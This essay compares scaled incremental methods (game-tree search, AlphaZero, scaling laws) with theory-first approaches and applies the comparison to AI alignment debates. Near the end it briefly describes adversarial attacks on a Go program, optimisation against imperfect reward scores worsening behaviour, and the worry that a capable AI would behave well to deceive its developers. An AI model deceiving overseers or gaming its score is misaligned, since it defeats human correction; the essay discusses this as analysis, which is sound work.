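# When scaled incremental methods solved problems thought to need a unifying theory, and what that implies for AI alignment

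## What it means to say a problem needs a theory first

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in lecture slides (2004) that bigger neural networks would not bring machines to human level and that the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas. Much bigger neural networks now solve research-level mathematics problems. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers still have only a limited understanding of how or why these networks work.

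To make a theory-first claim, as McCarthy did, is to claim that nobody will solve a problem, or solve it safely, until a foundational theory of it exists. This is usually a unifying theory, a compact set of principles from which one can derive the behaviour of a whole class of cases. Gravitation is the standard example, since one law covers both falling objects and the Moon. The alternative is a scaled incremental method, in which people improve a general procedure through many small steps and by adding data, computation or labour, with no new theory of the problem. Rich Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" is the best-known defence of this approach. A theory-first claim is refuted when someone achieves the stated task without the kind of theory that was supposed to be necessary.

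Alignment researchers now have the same dispute. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend, including where they cannot check what it does. Some researchers want to base alignment on a mathematical theory of agents' goals, reasoning and decisions, and call this work agent foundations. Others, who pursue prosaic alignment, try to align AI built with known machine-learning methods rather than wait for new principles of intelligence. Past claims that a problem needed a theory first are evidence in this dispute only if we keep track of what each one asserted.

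### Four claims under one name

People who say that a problem needs a theory first may mean any of four things.

1. The success claim: without a theory, nobody will manage the task at all.
2. The explanation claim: without a theory, nobody will be able to say why a working method works.
3. The guarantee claim: without a theory, nobody can be sure that the method will hold up in cases nobody has tried.
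4. The first-attempt claim: without a theory, nobody should expect to get it right the first time, before there are failures to learn from.

The chess programs of the 1950s played much worse than people had expected, McCarthy (1978) recalled in *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft encyclopedia article. One reason was that even a chess master who could program found it hard to write down how he analysed a position. An observer might have concluded that a champion program would need a theory of how strong players think.

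Playing chess well did not require a theory first. Programmers relied on search, which means having the computer try many possibilities and keep the best. A chess program tries moves, then the replies to them, then the replies to those. One master's program considered seven moves at each of four levels, or 2,401 final positions. The Northwestern University program that won the Minnesota open tournament in 1977 examined hundreds of thousands of positions for each move. Beating a world champion this way took about 200 million positions a second, according to *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007). IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997.

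This refutes the success claim for chess, but not the other claims. Deep Blue's victory explained little about how people play. McCarthy complained that chess programs substituted computation for understanding, and compared this to geneticists spending their careers breeding fruit flies to win races. The victory also didn't guarantee that the program would choose good moves, because a chess search normally has to stop before the game ends and estimate who is ahead. And Deep Blue failed on its first attempt, when it lost a match to Garry Kasparov in 1996. Its engineers were able to keep working on it and win the rematch because losing a chess match does little harm.

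In 1978, McCarthy wrote about chess, "Champion level play without excessive computation will require new ideas." Deep Blue used an enormous amount of computation, so its success doesn't refute his prediction. Many theory-first claims include a qualifier like "without excessive computation", which people tend to drop when they repeat the claim.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, accepted the guarantee claim but not the success claim. In a 1963 article, quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, Shannon described two ways to program a computer to solve problems. A decision procedure solves every problem in a given class, but the programmer must understand that class deeply and in full detail. Heuristic programs, which use rules of thumb, require less understanding, and Shannon expected "remarkable advances" from them within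 ten or twenty years.

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a related distinction between epistemic rigor, which is about establishing scientific understanding, and operational rigor, which is about reliable performance in use. He argues that modern AI has put operational rigor first. The distinction is useful but too coarse here, because it groups performing well with performing reliably. A system that usually does what its developers want may still lack any assurance for the cases they cannot check, and alignment includes those cases.

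### Marr's two types of theory

Advice to wait for a theory assumes that there is one to find. David Marr (1977), a vision researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence*. He first separated what a program computes, and why, from how it does so. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The transform has one mathematical theory but can be carried out in several ways, including a fast algorithm for digital computers and an optical method that uses coherent light. When a problem can be divided this way, Marr called the account of what is computed and why a Type 1 theory, which has to be found only once.

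Other problems may not divide. Many processes may act at once, and Marr wrote that in such a case their "interaction is its own simplest description". He called this a Type 2 theory. One can list the processes and run them, but no shorter statement describes how they interact.

Marr's "promising candidate" for a Type 2 problem was protein folding. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the problem is to predict how. Many influences act on the chain as it moves. Only a few matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and they change from moment to moment. A simplified theory has to leave some influences out, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. Marr noted that the most promising work of his day used brute force, simulating the chain in detail until it settled. AlphaFold, which later predicted protein structures with great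 success, used a different kind of brute force, learning from data on known proteins. Marr also suspected that the grammar of natural language might be a Type 2 problem.

Marr described a spectrum between the two types, with a risk at each end. Someone who builds a large, messy program for a problem that has a Type 1 theory may bury the key idea under small practical decisions, while someone who insists on a clean theory of a Type 2 problem may search forever. The choice is hard because finding a Type 1 theory settles which type the problem is, but a failed search doesn't show that no such theory exists. Marr therefore wanted people to judge a candidate Type 2 program strictly on performance, since its only virtue might be that it works.

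He also warned against trusting a neat theory just because it predicts well. Béla Julesz proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics. The rule fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself found patterns that differed in those statistics and still looked alike.

If a problem is of Marr's Type 2, the success claim is false whenever a collection of processes can be made to solve it. The explanation and guarantee claims may still be true, but there may be no compact theory that could satisfy them. Solving a problem by brute force therefore doesn't show that it is safe to leave unexplained.

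### McCarthy's Einsteins

The most quoted theory-first claim about AI is a joke of McCarthy's that circulates in several versions. The earliest version Muehlhauser found is in a 1977 article, in which McCarthy said that AI would require "conceptual breakthroughs" and that one wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". McCarthy added that "you want the Einsteins first" and guessed that AI would take between five and 500 years.

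A longer version adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. In *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Guillén Torres dates it to 1978 and writes that McCarthy said it with resignation, but gives no source. The 1977 wording is safer to quote, though its source is a journalist's article.

McCarthy's writings leave little doubt that he meant it. In the 1978 draft he wrote that human-level intelligence, outside narrow domains, was far off until somebody made a breakthrough in giving programs a general view of the world and of actions and events. In 2007 he reported that most AI researchers thought the field needed new fundamental ideas. He himself thought the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. On that view, hardware had not been the obstacle since about 1977, so more of it could not have solved the problem.

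McCarthy favoured writing down common-sense knowledge in mathematical logic, and he argued in the 2004 slides that if this approach reached human-level AI, its builders would understand how they had got there. But he allowed that a learning or evolutionary system might reach the same performance without that understanding. So even McCarthy held only a qualified form of the success claim, that a theory was very likely necessary for success, though he thought a theory valuable in any case.

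### How a method improves without a theory

The learning systems in McCarthy's concession improve by training. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its error, and shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction reduces that error. A language model trains on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next token. A number called the loss measures its error.

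The loss is one example of a score, which is a measure of success that a computer can calculate with little computation and often enough to guide improvement. Other examples are the result of a chess game and the result of checking a mathematical proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Training and search both depend on having a score, and without one, extra computation can't be directed toward improvement.

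With a score in hand, researchers can measure what more data and bigger models buy. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited training. The other letters are constants the researchers chose to fit the data.

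With a = 0.34, making the model ten times larger while keeping the data fixed shrinks the size term to 10^(−0.34), or about 46%, of its previous value. The total loss falls much less. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss from about 2.39 to 2.19, or 8%. Another tenfold increase, to 100 billion parameters, lowers it by only 0.09 more, so the loss keeps falling, but each further reduction takes many more parameters.

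The 2022 constants are best taken as illustrative. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed most of the data from a published graph and found that the constants fitted it badly, both because of rounding and because the original team's fitting program had stopped too early. The original team confirmed the second cause.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
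|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A and a | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and b | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Fall in the size term for a tenfold larger model | 54% | 55% |
| Data term at 100 billion tokens | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Loss at 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2.39 | 2.37 |

The refit barely changes the estimated effect of model size, but it attributes more of the loss to the unpredictability of text and less to a shortage of data. The original constants implied that the best use of a large compute budget was about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refit lowers that to about 20, which matches how the team had trained its own flagship model, Chinchilla.

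Later work has questioned the formula itself. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gets almost the same constants as the refit but finds that more flexible statistical methods fit the data better. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula fits its own data well but predicts less accurately the further it extrapolates to larger training runs. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that, on one large collection of runs, has about a third of the error when extrapolating in model size.

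Scaling laws are still useful. Hoffmann and colleagues used theirs to predict that the computation used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, would have produced a better model at a quarter of the size with four times the data. They built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The 2020 scaling law it replaced had implied that most of any extra computation should go into making models larger, partly because the earlier team had used one training schedule for every run. Many developers followed it and undertrained their models. A fitted curve can lead developers to good or bad decisions, and without a theory behind it, they can find out which only by running the experiment. A scaling law also predicts a model's average error on text but not what the model will be able to do, so it falls well short of a unifying theory.

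### Scoring a claim against its outcome

To judge a theory-first claim fairly, one has to establish who predicted what and when, what task they named, what happened, and how much theory the eventual solution contained. Identifying the original task matters because it is easy to substitute an easier one afterwards. The solution's use of theory also needs checking, because "it was just scaling" is often an exaggeration, and a solution can rely heavily on old theory without needing any new theory.

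McCarthy's claim shows how unclear the answers can be. He made it about human-level intelligence in 1977 and was still making it 30 years later. Researchers disagree about whether today's systems have reached that level, partly, as Nguyen points out, because they mean different things by intelligence. How much theory went into these systems is also debatable. Today's language models rest on the transformer, a network design from 2017. A defender of McCarthy could count that as one of his new ideas, although it is nothing like the general account of common sense he was asking for. His flat "no" to bigger neural networks looks like a mistake. His larger claim has been weakened but not refuted, because he never specified what would count as human level or how new an idea had to be.

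## The view that general methods with more computation win

McCarthy believed that hardware was no longer the obstacle to AI by about 1977. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. He argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods able to use more computation "are ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

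Sutton's explanation is that computation gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan as though the amount they have will stay the same. That is nearly true within a single project, where adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes one that can't. He described the pattern in four steps.

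1. Researchers try to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton also argued that the pattern should continue because the contents of minds are hopelessly complex. He thinks researchers should therefore stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents, and build in only methods that let a program discover such things for itself. In Marr's terms, Sutton treats most of intelligence as a Type 2 problem.

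Sutton's argument is about which methods end up performing best. If he is right, the success claim is usually false, but the explanation, guarantee and first-attempt claims could still be true. He also set no deadline. Whenever a program that relies on human knowledge is ahead, a supporter can answer that there isn't enough computation yet, so the argument is only as strong as its fit to actual cases.

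### More data in place of better rules

Ten years before Sutton's essay, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira made a similar argument about data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They adapted the title from an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner on why simple formulas describe nature so well. They doubted that simple formulas would ever describe human language as well, since an incomplete grammar of English already ran to more than 1,700 pages. They advised researchers to stop trying to write elegant theories and to learn from enormous collections of text, even messy ones. The collection Google released in 2006 had a trillion words, a million times more than the standard collection of the 1960s, and was full of spelling mistakes.

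Halevy and colleagues' clearest example came from photography. James Hays and Alexei Efros had written a program that removes an unwanted object from a picture and fills the hole with pixels from other people's photographs. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photographs to draw on, but the same algorithm worked well with millions. Halevy and colleagues suggested that many tasks have a similar data threshold. The number of possible photographs is astronomical, but people care about a limited number of distinctions, and a billion or so examples may cover them.

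Writing the knowledge down by hand was also expensive. Project Halo, an attempt to encode a chemistry textbook so that a computer could reason with it, cost $10,000 a page. At that price, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would have cost $10 quadrillion.

People often forget that "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" made its case for learning from data conditional on having many examples of the task done properly. Such learning had worked best in speech recognition and translation because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, and so leave behind huge numbers of examples. Where no such record exists, experts have to label examples by hand, which is slow, and they often disagree. Nobody has a large record of AI systems behaving well on tasks that people cannot check, which is one reason to be careful about applying this argument to alignment.

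Part of their advice has not held up well. They favoured memorising phrases and distrusted abstract representations with no counterpart in ordinary words, but today's language models depend on such representations, learned in training. Sutton's emphasis on learning with more computation fits later developments better than the advice to memorise.

### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. He thought such a program might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Ernest Davis judged that Deep Blue had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's speculation about chess, even though Kasparov had just beaten it in their 1996 match. Deep Blue contained so little knowledge about chess that it couldn't answer the question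 "What is checkmate?", yet it played extraordinarily good moves.

Davis still thought Hofstadter had been right about something deeper. Kasparov won the first match by stepping back from the game, working out which positions the program played badly and aiming for them. This was no longer enough to win the 1997 rematch.

The lines of play that Deep Blue searched form what programmers call a game tree. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead eight moves, four by each side, leads to 35^8, or about 2.25 trillion, final positions. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed about three hours to examine them all.

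Alpha-beta pruning saves most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program already knows that move A gives it an advantage. It starts on move B and finds a reply that guarantees the opponent at least a draw. Move B can't be better than A, so the program drops it without examining the other replies. In the ideal case, where the program happens to look at the best move first in every position, the number of final positions it has to examine falls from W^D to

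W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where W is the number of moves per position, D is the number of moves ahead, and the brackets round D/2 up and down. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, credits the most elegant proof to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore. For chess at depth eight, the formula gives 35^4 + 35^4 − 1 = 3,001,249. Three hours of work shrinks to about a sixtieth of a second.

No real program reaches the ideal, because a program that always knew the best move wouldn't need to search. Programmers got closer with rules of thumb, such as trying captures first, so human knowledge of chess helped even with the "brute force" part.

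Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) why his team trusted brute-force search. Until the late 1970s, most chess programmers tried to make the computer consider only the moves a thoughtful human would, and none of their programs got past the level of a keen club player. Programs that searched every move improved steadily with faster hardware. Each extra move of depth added 200 to 300 rating points, enough for the deeper program to win about four games in five against the shallower one. Hsu could extend this trend towards the world champion's rating, long before anyone fitted a scaling law to a language model.

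Deep Blue typically looked 12 moves ahead in every line and 40 or more in selected ones. It scored each final position by counting the pieces and adding points for other features of the position. Hsu thought these scores were probably no better than a middling amateur's judgment of a single position. The program made up for that by scoring a very large number of positions.

This may not have been a victory for a general method. Grandmasters helped to choose the features that Deep Blue scored, the program used a library of standard openings, and its 480 processors could only play chess. Hsu also found that better scoring and more selective search raised its rating, in addition to the gains from searching deeper. Jonathan Schaeffer, a leading builder of game-playing programs, credited the success of such programs to a better understanding of the problems and new algorithms as well as faster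 hardware.

This objection weakens Sutton's account but doesn't refute it. He acknowledged that Deep Blue used special hardware and software, and he was comparing it with programs designed to think about chess as people do. Massive search clearly beat those programs. Deep Blue doesn't show that knowledge of chess was useless, since its builders put a good deal of it into the machine.

Sutton recalled that the defeated researchers complained that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played chess. The complaint about generality was reasonable in 1997, because nobody could make the same approach work for Go.

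### Why Go held out

Two months after Deep Blue's win, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, as saying that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told the paper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program would have to "play smart like a person".

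Fotland's own program followed that advice. It recognised about 1,100 patterns of stones and some 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, and used them to narrow roughly 200 possible moves to five or ten. Hut said a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within a few months.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. Estimates of the average number of legal moves per position range from 200 to 250. The table applies the pruning formula to chess, with 35 moves, and to Go, with 250.

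| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Final positions, 8 moves ahead, no pruning | 2.3 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^19 |
| Final positions, 8 moves ahead, ideal pruning | 3.0 million | 7.8 billion |
| Final positions, 12 moves ahead, ideal pruning | 3.7 billion | 490 trillion |
| Time for the 12-move search at Deep Blue's speed | 18 seconds | 28 days |

Even with perfect pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed four weeks per move to search as far ahead in Go as Deep Blue did in chess.

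Scoring the final positions was harder still. Counting the pieces in chess gives a fair idea of who is ahead, but in Go a large group of stones may be doomed, and a single move can turn one player's territory into the other's. Hsu estimated that a program might have to search between a thousand and a million further positions to decide whether one group would survive, and a typical game can have more than ten such groups at once. Deep Blue's method relied on a quick, rough score, and no such score existed for Go.

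The Go expert Bob Myers combined the two problems and roughly estimated in the Taipei Times (2006) that a chess-style Go program would need about 10^27 times the computing power of a chess program. If power doubled every 18 months, that would take about 90 doublings, or 135 years, which put a strong program in the 22nd century. IEEE Spectrum (2014) still described it as "perhaps impossible" for a program to master Go by searching and scoring in the traditional way.

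Hsu disagreed, and in 2007 he predicted that brute force would produce a champion-level Go machine within ten years. He argued that better pruning would shrink the search tree and that the program could save time by reusing the results of local fights. He imagined a machine that searched more than 100 trillion positions a second. He was right about the date, but the program that succeeded searched far fewer positions and evaluated each one far better.

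### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The first big advance was a new way to score a position. In 2006, Go programmers began to adopt Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays many quick, partly random games from a position to the end and counts how often each side wins. The rules decide who has won a finished game, so the programmer no longer has to define what makes a position good. By 2013, such a program could beat a professional who gave it a four-stone head start.

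AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, added neural networks to this search. Silver, Nham and colleagues (2016) explained that exhaustive search of Go is infeasible, but that a program can reduce both the depth and the breadth of the tree. One network estimated who would win from a given position, so the search could stop early. Another proposed promising moves, so the search could ignore most of the rest. The team trained the networks first on games between strong human players and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0. In March 2016, less than nineteen years after Hut's estimate of a hundred years, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

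AlphaGo still relied heavily on human knowledge. It had learned from human games, and its designers had supplied hand-written information about the board, such as whether a well-known capturing sequence would work. In 2017 DeepMind removed both. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules, started from random play, and learned entirely from games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

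A more general version, AlphaZero, then learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its training as a loop.

1. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of the result.
2. A tree search uses these outputs to explore the position. It favours moves that it has visited rarely, that the network thinks likely, and that have led to good estimates so far.
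3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. It plays both sides until the game ends, with a result z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and its move probabilities move closer to the search's choices, which usually improve on the network's first guess. The next games start from the better network.

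Training mainly reduces the error (z − v)² − π·log p, where z is the game's result, v is the network's prediction of that result, p is the network's move probabilities and π is the search's. The formula contains nothing specific to chess or Go. The rules of the game affect training by determining the legal moves and the result.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, a champion program in the tradition of Deep Blue. The short training time understates the computation involved, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. In a 100-game match, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72. It beat the champion shogi program by 90 games to 8, with two draws. AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but its network directed its search to the more promising ones.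 Some chess programmers objected that DeepMind had given Stockfish too little memory and an artificial time limit. In response, DeepMind ran a 1,000-game match under more normal conditions and published the results in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

These results answer the complaint that computer chess relied on tricks that would work nowhere else. The phrase "brute force" only partly fits AlphaZero, because most of its enormous computation went into learning what a good position looks like, and very little into searching during a game. Fotland was right that Deep Blue's kind of search would not master Go, but programmers did not have to supply the understanding themselves, as he had expected.

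DeepMind's method was more general than the programs it produced. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### What happened to the hand-built programs

Stockfish's programmers learned from their defeat by AlphaZero but kept their program's alpha-beta search. In 2020 they added a small neural network to score positions, using a design that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi. Because a move changes only a few pieces, the program can update most of the network's calculation instead of repeating it. This makes the network fast enough for a deep search on an ordinary processor. The programmers trained later versions partly on data from Leela Chess Zero, a public re-creation of AlphaZero. By 2024 they had deleted all the hand-written scoring rules.

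Stockfish's scoring of positions fits Sutton's pattern closely, since learning replaced decades of human chess knowledge. Its search fits less well, because Stockfish kept alpha-beta search and many refinements that its programmers had developed for chess, and it has remained at or near the top of computer chess.

Superhuman strength has not made game programs dependable. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a public Go program that uses AlphaGo Zero's approach. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It didn't play Go well, but it lured KataGo into blunders that a human would easily avoid. A strong amateur then learned to do the same without a computer's help. A follow-up study in 2024 tested three defences, and new attacks defeated all of them. More computation refuted the success claim for Go, but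 the guarantee claim would have been correct.

### Brooks's objection

A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people were still applying their ingenuity, but to different parts of the work. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard tool for recognising objects in images and also the basis of AlphaGo's networks. It applies the same small filter at every point of an image, because its designers knew that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. A network that had to learn this from scratch would need many times more computation to train. Brooks also counted choosing the training method and labelling the data as building in human knowledge.

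Brooks also argued that current networks lacked necessary knowledge. A few pieces of tape had led one network to classify a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and recognize red in any light. Finally, he questioned the economics of relying on more computation. The computing power of chips was growing more slowly, the largest training runs were already beyond the budgets of universities, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

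Sutton had already granted some of this. His essay lists convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" among the things that modern vision networks still use. He objected to building in what people have discovered about the world, but supported building in methods of discovery. Convolution blurs this distinction because it is a method of learning that relies on a fact about images.

AlphaZero is a partial test of this view. Silver and colleagues noted that convolution suits Go, where a local pattern means much the same thing anywhere on the board. It suits chess less well, because a pawn's options depend on its rank and a queen can cross the board in one move. They used the same network design with nearly the same settings for both games, and it worked. AlphaGo Zero had also used the fact that a rotated or reflected Go board is equivalent to the original. AlphaZero did not use this fact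 and still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

Vision research later moved in Sutton's direction. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied the transformer, which was designed for text, to images. Their model had much less built-in knowledge of how images work than convolutional networks do. It did worse than those networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on hundreds of millions. Built-in knowledge helped when data was scarce and became a handicap when it was plentiful, as we would expect from Sutton's second and third steps.

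Brooks's point about cost has held up better. Developers have compensated for slower progress in individual chips by buying far more of them, which only a few organisations can afford. Sutton's lesson is therefore of limited use to someone who needs a solution soon or has a small budget. Brooks was also right that each success took a lot of human design, but what people designed were ways to learn and search, and they didn't need a unifying theory of chess, Go or vision to do it.

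### Do language models follow the lesson?

Sutton doubts that large language models confirm his essay, though many people treat them as its best confirmation. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he agreed that the models use massive computation, but pointed out that they also take in a vast amount of human knowledge from text that people wrote. He expected that they would run short of such text and that systems that learn from their own experience would outperform them. He also said that predicting text is not a real goal, because the model gets no feedback from the world on whether it did the right thing.

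Sutton's critics can answer him with his own 2019 essay. The mistake it describes is researchers deciding how a program should represent the world, and nobody decided that for language models. People wrote the text for other reasons, and a general training method extracted what was useful in it. Developers have also added the kind of learning Sutton wants. They have models attempt mathematics problems or write programs, check the results automatically, and reward success. Similarly, AlphaGo started with human games, and AlphaGo Zero later learned without them. It is unclear whether language models will also be able to do without human text, because a game's rules can generate unlimited practice and a final score, and most uses of language have neither.

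The disagreement shows a weakness in the bitter lesson as a guide to prediction. If its author and its admirers can't agree on whether the most important recent example counts, the distinction between general methods and built-in knowledge is too unclear to be used to predict which approach will win.

### Extending the view to alignment

Paul Christiano, who later led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, made the case for prosaic alignment in a 2016 essay. He argued that developers might build human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, perhaps by training a large neural network with reinforcement learning and giving it some kind of memory. If so, alignment researchers already know roughly what kind of system they will face and have no reason to wait. They can state the problem concretely and run experiments on existing systems. Finding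 out early that such systems can't be aligned would also be valuable, because it would give developers a strong reason to agree to hold back.

Christiano's argument relies on only one part of the bitter lesson, the possibility that capable AI will arrive without a theory of intelligence. If it does, alignment researchers who are waiting for that theory may not have it when they need it. Christiano did not conclude from this that alignment would be easy or would need no theory. He thought nobody knew how to align such a system, and that building one would not necessarily teach anyone how.

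A more ambitious proposal is to apply Sutton's advice to safety by looking for safety methods that improve as computation grows. If computation keeps growing, a method that depends on a fixed amount of human effort will fall behind the systems it is supposed to control. Christiano saw a template for a method that scales in AlphaGo Zero, whose search turns a network's quick guesses into better moves, which the network then learns to imitate. In a 2017 essay he proposed replacing the search with a person who splits a hard question into easier ones and hands them to copies of the current AI. The combined answer should be better than any single copy could give. Developers would train the next version to match that answer, then repeat the process.

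Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a related method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and point out flaws in each other's case, and a person decides who won. The advantage is that the judge has to follow only one line of argument, much as someone can check who won a game without examining every way it could have been played. In an idealised mathematical version, a judge who can check only short, simple arguments could use a debate between perfect players to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without the debate, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

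OpenAI adopted the general idea in 2023, when it announced a plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research and then run it at very large scale. The company disbanded the team responsible within a year, but in 2025 it still listed "methods that scale" among its safety principles.

The comparison with Go is weakest on scoring. AlphaGo Zero could improve without human help because the rules gave it the correct result of every game, which exposed mistakes in the network's estimates. Alignment has no equivalent source of correct scores, so developers use human ratings, or a second network trained to predict them. Enough optimisation against an imperfect score makes behaviour worse, as Leo Gao and colleagues found in experiments in 2022. Supporters of debate and of Christiano's scheme reply that these methods are meant to improve the score, since AI assistance lets people judge work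 they could not have judged alone. This requires honest assistance to improve at exposing errors at least as fast as more capable systems improve at hiding them. The PSPACE result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, so it can't show whether this will happen with real debaters and judges.

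## The view that alignment needs a foundational theory first

According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, the missing score is only part of the problem. *AGI Ruin* (2022) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people. In it, he argued that even if developers had a perfect record on systems too weak to do harm, they would learn little from it about how a dangerous system will behave.

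His best-known case for theory is a 2018 dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, set in a world where engineers have aeroplanes and simple rockets but not calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso expects a pilot to reach the Moon by aiming at it and correcting course on the way. Beth, a mathematician, suspects that steering fins stop working that high up and that the right path is not very straight. Her institute studies the easier question of how fast a cannonball would have to leave an ideal cannon to circle a perfectly round, airless planet for ever.

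In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alfonso objects that nobody is going to fire a spaceplane out of a cannon. Beth agrees, but thinks that people who can't work out how fast a cannonball must go to orbit the Earth have no hope of plotting a course to the Moon. Under Newton's theory, that speed is √(gR), where g is the acceleration of gravity at the surface and R is the Earth's radius, or about 7.9 kilometres a second. Nobody has to launch anything to calculate it, and Yudkowsky wants a similar way to predict what an AI system will do in conditions nobody has tried. Beth thinks a design needs a rigorous argument behind it to work, though having one doesn't guarantee that it will.

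### The argument in three premises

The theory-first argument for alignment, as Yudkowsky and his allies make it, comes down to this:

1. A system capable enough to be dangerous will behave differently from the weaker systems that developers could safely test.
2. The first serious failure may be irreversible, so developers won't be able to learn from it.
3. Without a theory, nobody can tell a real solution from one that only looks right.

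If all three are true, developers who rely on trial and error will one day have to trust an untried method with everything at stake, with no good way to choose it. This argument combines the first-attempt claim and the guarantee claim. It is not the success claim, because Yudkowsky says people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

The rocket dialogue relies on the difference between tested and untested conditions and on the difficulty of recognising a solution. It leaves out irreversibility, as several of its first readers complained. Alfonso could launch rockets and watch where they go, and real rocket engineers learned a great deal from rockets that exploded.

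*AGI Ruin* centres on irreversibility. Yudkowsky wrote that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having to succeed on the first critical try, the first time an unaligned system would be able to kill everyone. He expects tests to mislead because developers have to train a system where its mistakes are harmless, then rely on it where they aren't, and a more capable system has options that the weaker one didn't. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for leaving descendants, and their behaviour more or less served that end for a long time, until people became capable enough to invent contraception. Yudkowsky calls human evolution the only observed case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence, which makes it relevant but also means that he is generalising from one example.

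He also argued that many alignment problems won't show up in systems too weak to be dangerous. One problem he expected was that a superintelligent system would behave well to deceive its developers. He didn't know how early this would first appear compared with the other alignment problems of superintelligence. He guessed that it would fall near the middle, in which case about half of them would first appear later. Far weaker models have since deceived people in experiments, so researchers can study that problem early, though this doesn't tell them how many others are still to come.

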